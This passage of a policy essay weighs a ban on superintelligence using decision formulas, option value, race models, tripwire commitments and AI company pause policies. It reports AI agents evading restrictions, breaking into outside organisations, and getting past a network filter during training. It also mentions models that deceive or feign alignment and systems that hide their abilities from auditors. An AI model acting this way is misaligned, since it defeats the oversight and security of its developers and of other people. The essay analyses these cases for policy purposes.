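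Rebecca Roache argued in a 2008 reply to Nordmann that an unlikely outcome can deserve attention if enough is at stake, and that refusing to discuss speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance while they could still change course. People who wait until a technology is certain to arrive before thinking about it have also lost the chance to decide whether they want it.

Both have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Roache defends discussion, and a speculative danger is a good subject for that. Nordmann's warning matters more when somebody proposes a criminal law, because a law requires a stronger case for the "if" than a discussion does. His examples also differ from superintelligence, since nobody in 2007 was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on brain implants.

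David Resnik, a bioethicist, suggests judging whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, precision, explanatory power and analogy with known cases, even when nobody can give a probability. The case against superintelligence is fairly coherent. It also has some analogies, since AI agents have already evaded their restrictions and broken into other companies' systems. But it lacks precision, because nobody can describe the machine or say how it would defeat us.

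For the feared catastrophe to happen, AI would have to take over most AI research, become far better than people at nearly everything, escape control, and then do irreparable harm. METR's work at Anthropic is evidence about the start of this sequence. The hacking incidents are evidence that control can fail, though they involved much weaker systems. The last step is supported only by theory. A critic of the ban can reasonably say that this falls short of a known danger, though a supporter can reasonably reply that there was never this much evidence for grey goo.

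### A precaution in proportion

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that the mere possibility of harm is not enough to justify a precaution. His version of the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, starts from the idea that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. The people deciding then choose a safety target and set the lowest standard of evidence that does not both support a precaution and condemn it. If several precautions pass this test, they should choose the least burdensome.

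The imaginary pandemic of 2045 shows why the mere possibility of harm is too weak a standard to pass Steel's test. Legislators could instead require a credible scientific account of how the harm would happen. Many AI researchers think they can give one for superintelligence. Hardly anyone can give one for a pandemic that would kill everybody and that only superintelligence could prevent, so the pandemic would no longer block a ban. A war over enforcing the ban is more credible. A worldwide halt might therefore fail the test if it were imposed by force, but pass if the leading countries joined willingly.

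Steel's preference for the cheapest precaution gives critics a stronger argument, because the monitoring and audits that ITIF favours would cost far less than stopping frontier training. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, add that precaution gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the danger. A government that doesn't know which systems are dangerous can begin with independent tests and a register of chips, and learn from both.

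But the least burdensome precaution still has to meet the safety target. If the target is that nobody builds a superintelligence they can't control, audits will meet it only if auditors can recognise a dangerous system in time and have the power to stop it. Auditors could easily miss a system that becomes dangerous within a single training run, or one that can hide its abilities.

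## How likely must superintelligence be for a ban now to be worth it?

A government that declines to ban superintelligence today can still ban it later, when it knows more. A ban now is premature if waiting for better evidence and then acting would turn out better. That comparison depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that superintelligence becomes buildable in the period the law covers
- q, the chance that building it causes a catastrophe
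- e, the share of that risk that a ban removes
- w, the chance that a later ban would still work as well
- L, the loss in a catastrophe
- C, the extra cost of acting now, such as inspections and abandoned research, which people pay whether or not superintelligence is possible

Acting now wins when

p × q × e × (1 − w) × L > C

The left side is the expected loss that a ban today would prevent and a later one would not.

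As an invented example, let L = 1, C = 0.001, q = 0.1 and e = 0.5. If L stands for the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive, then C is as bad as 8.2 million deaths. If a later ban has an 80% chance of working, a ban now is worthwhile when p is above 0.001/(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 10%. This break-even p falls to 2% if a later ban would be useless, and rises to 100% if a later ban is 98% likely to work.

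So the dispute is about w as much as p. On these numbers, someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance should still support the ban if it is now or never, but someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming should oppose it if a later ban is almost sure to work. Dean Ball sees an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within twenty years but objects to big early rules. With p at 85% and the other numbers unchanged, someone holding that position would need to be about 98% confident in later action. If the losses from a ban are ten times as large, 76% confidence is enough.

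The further off superintelligence is, the lower p is for any given period, and the more time a government has to act later, which usually raises w. But w can fall while superintelligence is still far away, for example because chips spread and developers need less compute.

The type of ban affects the break-even p only through the ratio of the ban's cost to the risk it removes. For example, an end-product ban that costs a tenth as much as precursor limits, and removes a tenth as much of the risk, has the same break-even p.

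### Counting what a ban would delay

The formula so far ignores the good that a superintelligence might do. Let B be the benefit people lose if the ban delays a superintelligence that would have gone well. The test becomes

p × [q × e × (1 − w) × L − (1 − q) × B] > C

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.0076 of everyone alive. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, an even more optimistic assumption than Bostrom's, each year of delay would add 0.0076 to B. The table gives the break-even p for different delays.

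| Chance that a later ban works | No benefits lost | One year's delay | Two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 32% | never worthwhile |
| 98% | 100% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

"Never worthwhile" in the table means that the ban does more harm than good even if superintelligence is certain to become buildable. If a later ban would be useless, this is the case when a ban now delays superintelligence by more than about seven years. That limit rises to 28 years if the chance of catastrophe is 30% instead of 10%, and it rises further if L includes future generations. A permanent ban is therefore much harder to justify this way than a temporary one, unless the danger is very large or the benefits are much smaller than Bostrom hopes.

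### Who can claim option value?

Option value is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed a version of the idea for decisions about wild land.

Suppose a dam is worth £60 million if a government builds it this year and £50 million if it builds next year. The untouched valley is worth either £100 million or nothing, with equal chances, and surveyors will know which within a year. If the government had to make a final choice now, it would build, because £60 million is more than the valley's average value of £50 million. But if it waits, it can keep the valley if the valley is valuable and build the dam if not. Waiting is therefore worth £75 million on average, which is more than the £60 million from building now. The chance to learn adds £25 million to the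 value of leaving the valley alone this year.

A government that postpones a dam can still build it later, but it can't restore a valley once it has flooded it. Supporters of a ban can make the same argument about superintelligence, since a parliament can repeal a law but nobody can undo an extinction. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats even research as irreversible, because people who have learned to build bombs "will always know how to".

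But the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If a ban delays a cure, the patients who die waiting can't be brought back, and a research team that breaks up may never re-form. Critics can also argue that waiting preserves option value, because a parliament that hasn't legislated yet can still write a better law. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and the two sides disagree about which that is.

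Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the surveyors had to dig up the valley to learn its value, they would learn nothing by waiting.

### Learning by waiting or by doing

Economists who model AI disagree about this. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that we learn about the danger simply by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance that the technology will cause one, to about 8% after 20 years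 and 3% after 40.

The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a more promising technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up only a small part of the total benefits when they grow quickly. The result holds only if the potential damage is large compared with what the technology produces.

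With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, their formula has no sector adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. This delay results partly from their assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old, so it is weaker support for a moratorium than it appears. Their model also limits the damage to sectors that have adopted the technology, but a superintelligence might not stay confined to those sectors. They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution.

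Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only when people use AI, and sooner if more people use it. In an invented example with two periods, using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period but has a 28% chance of also doing damage of 4.

- If people can stop using AI, they should adopt it everywhere at once. They expect to lose 0.12 in the first period but learn whether AI is harmful. They then drop it or keep a benefit of 1, which is worth 0.72 on average, so they gain 0.60 overall.
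- If they can't stop, adopting AI everywhere loses 0.12 twice. But they can still gain about 0.03 by starting with 40% of uses and expanding only if no harm appears.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans concludes that governments should prefer small-scale experiments to a pause. He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which people can still respond. An experiment with superintelligence might not leave them that chance. His argument is a good one for weaker systems, since the hacking incidents of 2026 taught legislators things they might not have learned by waiting. A halt on all frontier training would end some of that learning.

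A later model, from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows for both kinds of learning. The regulator doesn't know what a developer has learned or how much the developer cares about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. A ban is a speed limit of zero, but the theorem doesn't determine when the limit should be zero, because that depends on the regulator's beliefs about the danger and the benefits.

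### What a delay buys

A temporary ban reduces the risk only if something improves before it ends. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this with a scenario that uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the scenario, going at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that dominates top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months.

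To do both, safety researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if they have all of the company's compute, so the work needs about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed in the scenario, no rule can do both. One of Gan's policies, at the lowest productivity for which it is sure to work, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

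Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would mean an e of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the example. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so e is as much a guess as p.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing laws on guesses about the chance of extinction by AI. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can use physics and records of small impacts to estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike, but extinction by AI has no similar precedent or comparable theory. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

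In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

Forecasters' track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. This forecaster exaggerates any danger less likely than 1%, yet under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments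 should not restrict AI development and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

The break-even formula partly answers this objection, because a legislator needs to know only whether the risk is above a threshold. With the example's values for cost and effectiveness, the combined chance p × q has to exceed 1% if a later ban has an 80% chance of working. The experts' median is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it. The threshold drops to 0.2%, below both medians, if a later ban would be useless, and rises to 10%, above both, if a later ban is 98% likely to work. The eightfold disagreement between the groups therefore matters only for values of w that put the threshold between their medians.

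However, the forecasters probably allowed for the chance that governments would step in later, so putting their figures into the formula would count that chance twice. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related problem, that AI has no clear baseline without precautions because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, because a liberal state shouldn't do so based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a strong argument against long prison sentences but a weaker one against a register of chips. It is also a principle about fairness, not evidence that the danger is small.

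They also do not reject all forecasts. They write that if they agreed with Metaculus's forecast of a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. They disagree because the Metaculus question measured intelligence by exam results.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

If L is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify a ban. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. If that makes L a million times larger, the break-even p falls from 10% to one in ten million, assuming a later ban has an 80% chance of working and ignoring lost benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, since a big enough loss makes the evidence almost irrelevant. Bostrom himself published a parody in 2009, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over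 his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward the next day.

Supporters of a ban can reply that they don't rely on tiny chances. Scher and colleagues write that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such estimates, but a critic who thinks nobody knows the probability can't also insist that it is tiny. The break-even figures of 2% and 10% also counted only people alive today.

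As with Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle, vast stakes can also count against a ban, because a worldwide halt might have a small chance of leading to permanent tyranny. A very large L therefore isn't enough to show which policy is better.

Some decision theorists would ignore chances below a certain level. Whether a danger falls below that level depends on the period they consider, because a chance of one in a million each day is about one in 2,700 over a year.

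Average risk estimates can also mislead when the estimates behind them differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, as Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%. The average is about 5%, yet there is an even chance that a ban would achieve almost nothing. A government that has to decide once and for all should still use the average, but it would do better to wait if it could find out in time which figure is right.

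### When rivals would rather stop

How much risk a ban removes also depends on other countries. Critics say that each country will keep racing out of self-interest, even if all would be better off stopping. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use game theory to argue that self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium instead.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and less if the other state does, down to 0 if the winner takes all. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would hurt both states equally. A state that pauses is slower but never loses control.

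The formulas in the appendix imply that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little randomness will both race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. If the loser keeps 30% of the benefits, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is ahead may pause while the other races to overtake it.

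A government that equated loss of control with extinction would surely be above the upper threshold. But the model makes pausing look unusually attractive because it assumes that if both states pause, one of them still wins a perfectly safe superintelligence. A pause therefore removes all the danger and gives up none of the benefits, which makes it closer to a careful slowdown than to the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. The model also leaves out secret cheating. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

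Roussel and colleagues say that their model includes uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins the race. Adding a chance that nobody can build superintelligence would shrink the expected gains and losses from racing by the same proportion, so the thresholds would stay the same. In a contest like this, doubts about feasibility matter only if pausing itself causes a loss, like C in the break-even formula.

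They accept that competition still dominates world politics, but cite polls, expert warnings and safety summits since 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control. President Trump's talk of winning superintelligence suggests continued competition, because a government has more reason to race the more it thinks the winner will gain.

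## Can restrictions be written now and take effect later?

A government can pass a law now that restricts nobody until AI reaches a stated ability, or one that lapses unless legislators renew it. Both are alternatives to banning superintelligence today or starting from nothing once the danger is clearer.

### Tripwires

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out the best-known design of this kind. A company or government promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky calls the triggering ability a tripwire. He helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and is married to Anthropic's president.

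In his main example, a model crosses the tripwire if it could coach a novice through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests setting the threshold at a chance of success above 10% for a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent users from extracting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

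People can agree to restrictions that take effect later without agreeing on when a model that triggers them will arrive. Those who expect one soon also expect the safeguards to apply soon, while those who think one will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is hard because nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but passing is only weak evidence that it can. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once tests suggest a model is near the tripwire.

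The required size of the buffer depends on how quickly the government can respond. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, roughly the rate at which METR's time horizons have grown. A government that began drafting a law only when a model crossed the tripwire might need three years, as the European Union did for its AI Act. The ability would double nine times in that time, so the tripwire would have to be set at 1/512 of the dangerous level, where it would catch many harmless models. If the law already existed and inspectors needed a year to start enforcing it, an eighth of the dangerous level would be low enough.

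Someone still has to choose the level that triggers the restrictions. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a 2024 proposal to halt AI before humans lose control of it, would leave that choice to government AI safety institutes. A reader of the proposal objected that this postpones the crucial details. Legislatures often let agencies settle technical details, but here those details determine whether the law starts restricting anyone in 2027 or in 2060.

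### What companies did with their promises

Anthropic adopted a policy of this type in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

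In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits to the recommendations only where it is confident that its rivals are following them.

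Anthropic (2026) gives another reason in its announcement of the change: the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also had ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found its uncertain results a weak argument for action by other companies or governments.

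The same problem affects the tripwire most relevant to superintelligence. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. METR's November estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic isn't directly comparable, because METR used a different baseline and didn't attribute all of the speedup to AI. But even from inside the company, METR couldn't tell whether the pace of progress had more than doubled.

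Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates Anthropic's honesty but thinks it has basically given up on hard commitments. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would eventually need regulation. Anthropic's retreat is therefore better evidence against voluntary tripwires than against legal ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but companies still set most of the thresholds themselves. A regulator would also face the ambiguity Anthropic describes, and might have to defend its reading of the tests in court.

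Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, both companies paused some work anyway. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it then suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

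So competition does not make pausing impossible. But these companies paused in response to incidents, and they decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Incidents are easier to recognise than abilities, but they happen after the system has done something wrong. Waiting for an incident before pausing is acceptable if the damage is limited to a few break-ins, but a poor approach if the first serious failure could be too severe to recover from.

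One pause followed a tripwire at OpenAI. In August the company said it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of its scale for hacking ability, and it stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at that level, and two days later it began releasing a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could not have continued developing a model that still scored Critical after safeguards. OpenAI had since revised the framework, and it judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

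*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes acting on promises people might have made earlier. A cautious person in 2020 might have wanted a pause if AI deceived people or pretended to be aligned, and models have since done such things or come close. This is a fair warning that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But anyone who decides today what they would have promised in 2020 already knows which triggers AI has met.

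### Stages and expiry dates

A treaty can also introduce its restrictions gradually. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that might lead to the halt they want, though they call the sequence hypothetical and do not recommend it:

1. The United States and China promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
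3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how each side uses its chips.
4. The agreement takes effect, including the limits on training and research.
5. Governments direct resources to the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

A critic could support the first two stages without believing in superintelligence, since rivals can use hotlines and advance notice for many dangerous technologies. But Scher and colleagues don't name any ability, event or date that would move countries from one stage to the next. So governments could stay at the second stage indefinitely while the chips and methods that worry MIRI continue to spread.

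Once in force, the draft agreement would last indefinitely. Its members would review it every three years, but an amendment would need consensus in an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the restrictions in place even after everyone else had concluded that superintelligence was impossible. A country could leave after a year's notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

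An expiry date reverses that default, because supporters have to win another vote to keep the restriction. American experience suggests that the vote may have little to do with new evidence. The Patriot Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress let the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, while researchers still disagreed about its effects. Legislators could likewise make a ban on superintelligence permanent out of habit, or let it lapse when it was most needed. They could reduce both risks by requiring an independent assessment before each vote.

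### How much evidence first?

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster. They favoured measures such as testing models before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, monitoring harms afterwards, and protecting independent researchers from legal threats.

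Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had answered earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published that February. They warned that demanding strong evidence before regulating favours inaction and leads to neglect of risks that are hard to study. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used the same demand to delay rules. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to begin with regulation that produces evidence, and listed 15 aims, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

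The two groups largely agree on those first steps. An earlier paper by advocates of evidence-based policy, which Transformer discussed in 2024, even called for a blueprint that matches conditions, such as specific model capabilities, to policy responses. Transformer noted that this closely resembled if-then commitments. The groups differ more over what governments may do while evidence is missing. The tobacco comparison is a good argument for making AI companies reveal what they know. It is a weaker argument for prohibiting superintelligence, because cigarettes were already killing people whom researchers could count, while superintelligence doesn't exist.

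The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by about a hundred experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities advance suddenly. The experts thought the dilemma might be eased by measures that new evidence of risk would trigger, or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release.

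### Preparing without prohibiting

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will lead the two camps to agree. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they also argue that compromise is unlikely to work, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. For example, keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would give those few more power over everyone else.

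Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research into how criminals actually use AI and by monitoring its failures. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions, speculative in the same sense as the threat from the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. The true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, and research could help to show whether it is. But the astronomers were measuring an asteroid that already existed. Research on today's models can't observe a superintelligence, though it can test some of the assumptions behind the fear.

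Narayanan and Kapoor would build resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend many measures that they think would help however AI develops, such as supporting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, and creating early-warning systems. They would also cautiously promote competition and open models, though they recognise that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course, but this helps less with open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

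*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restricting access to powerful models would gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. It favors screening orders for synthetic DNA, which hinders attackers whether or not they use AI, and paying people to find flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use. But these measures, like a ban, could come too late, because they need money from legislators and cooperation among agencies. The paper acknowledges that American governments have done little so far.

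These defences would be valuable even if superintelligence were impossible. They are less reassuring if it is possible, because the attackers they have worked against so far were human. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders will have powerful AI too, but this helps only if that AI is under control.

### Superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project took a middle position in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

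Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side could audit. Companies could keep training models for business, but only below a capability limit that the two countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries would stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, keep those systems in guarded data centres, and use them to work on making superintelligence safe.

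The planners also fear going too slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and this one might within a few decades. They estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to produce a decisive military AI. Better chips and methods would also make secret projects easier. The agreement should therefore achieve its purpose within a decade or two, whereas MIRI's halt has no end date.

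The politics may be the weakest part. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the scenario needs political leaders to accept by about 2028 that they are in a race to superintelligence, an idea that sounds absurd to most of them now. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen.

By November the group thought that AI might well dominate top experts before 2028, and the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to prepare. If the forecast is right, the agreement could easily come too late. Alexander concedes that if AI is on course for only modest innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything", but adds that the plan then wouldn't matter much either way. That understates the burden, because governments would have moved and inspected most of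 the world's AI chips for little benefit. The ceiling itself would be less of a burden, since it restricts only developers whose models would exceed it.

### Which objections remain

Dormant rules are a good answer to critics who think superintelligence is distant. In the previous section's formula, a tripwire raises w, the chance that a later ban would still work. If inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing in time and the government has a 90% chance of then enforcing the ban, w is 81%. With the example's other numbers, and ignoring lost benefits, an immediate ban is then worthwhile only if the chance of superintelligence exceeds about 10%. If a later ban would be useless, that threshold falls to 2%. A critic who fears a premature ban therefore has good reason to support tripwires. Campaigners could accept the calculation and still think a 19% chance that the later ban fails is too dangerous.

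If superintelligence is impossible, a well-chosen tripwire requires little work beyond testing, but a badly chosen one could still stop useful work, because AI might double the speed of research without ever outperforming everyone. Tripwires also avoid most of the dispute over whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, because they refer to particular abilities rather than a single scale of intelligence.

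The objection that nobody knows what form superintelligence will take is harder to answer. Anthropic described its early safety levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it didn't know what safeguards much more capable models would need. Legislators could leave those details to a regulator, and the narrower measures that the British government is exploring might do this. But then nobody would know in advance how much the law would forbid, which is close to Dean Ball's worry about early rules.

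Castro's argument about China also still applies, because an American tripwire would stop only American companies. A tripwire shared with China would require each government to trust the other's test results, so the 2040 plan puts auditors in the data centres before it relies on a ceiling.
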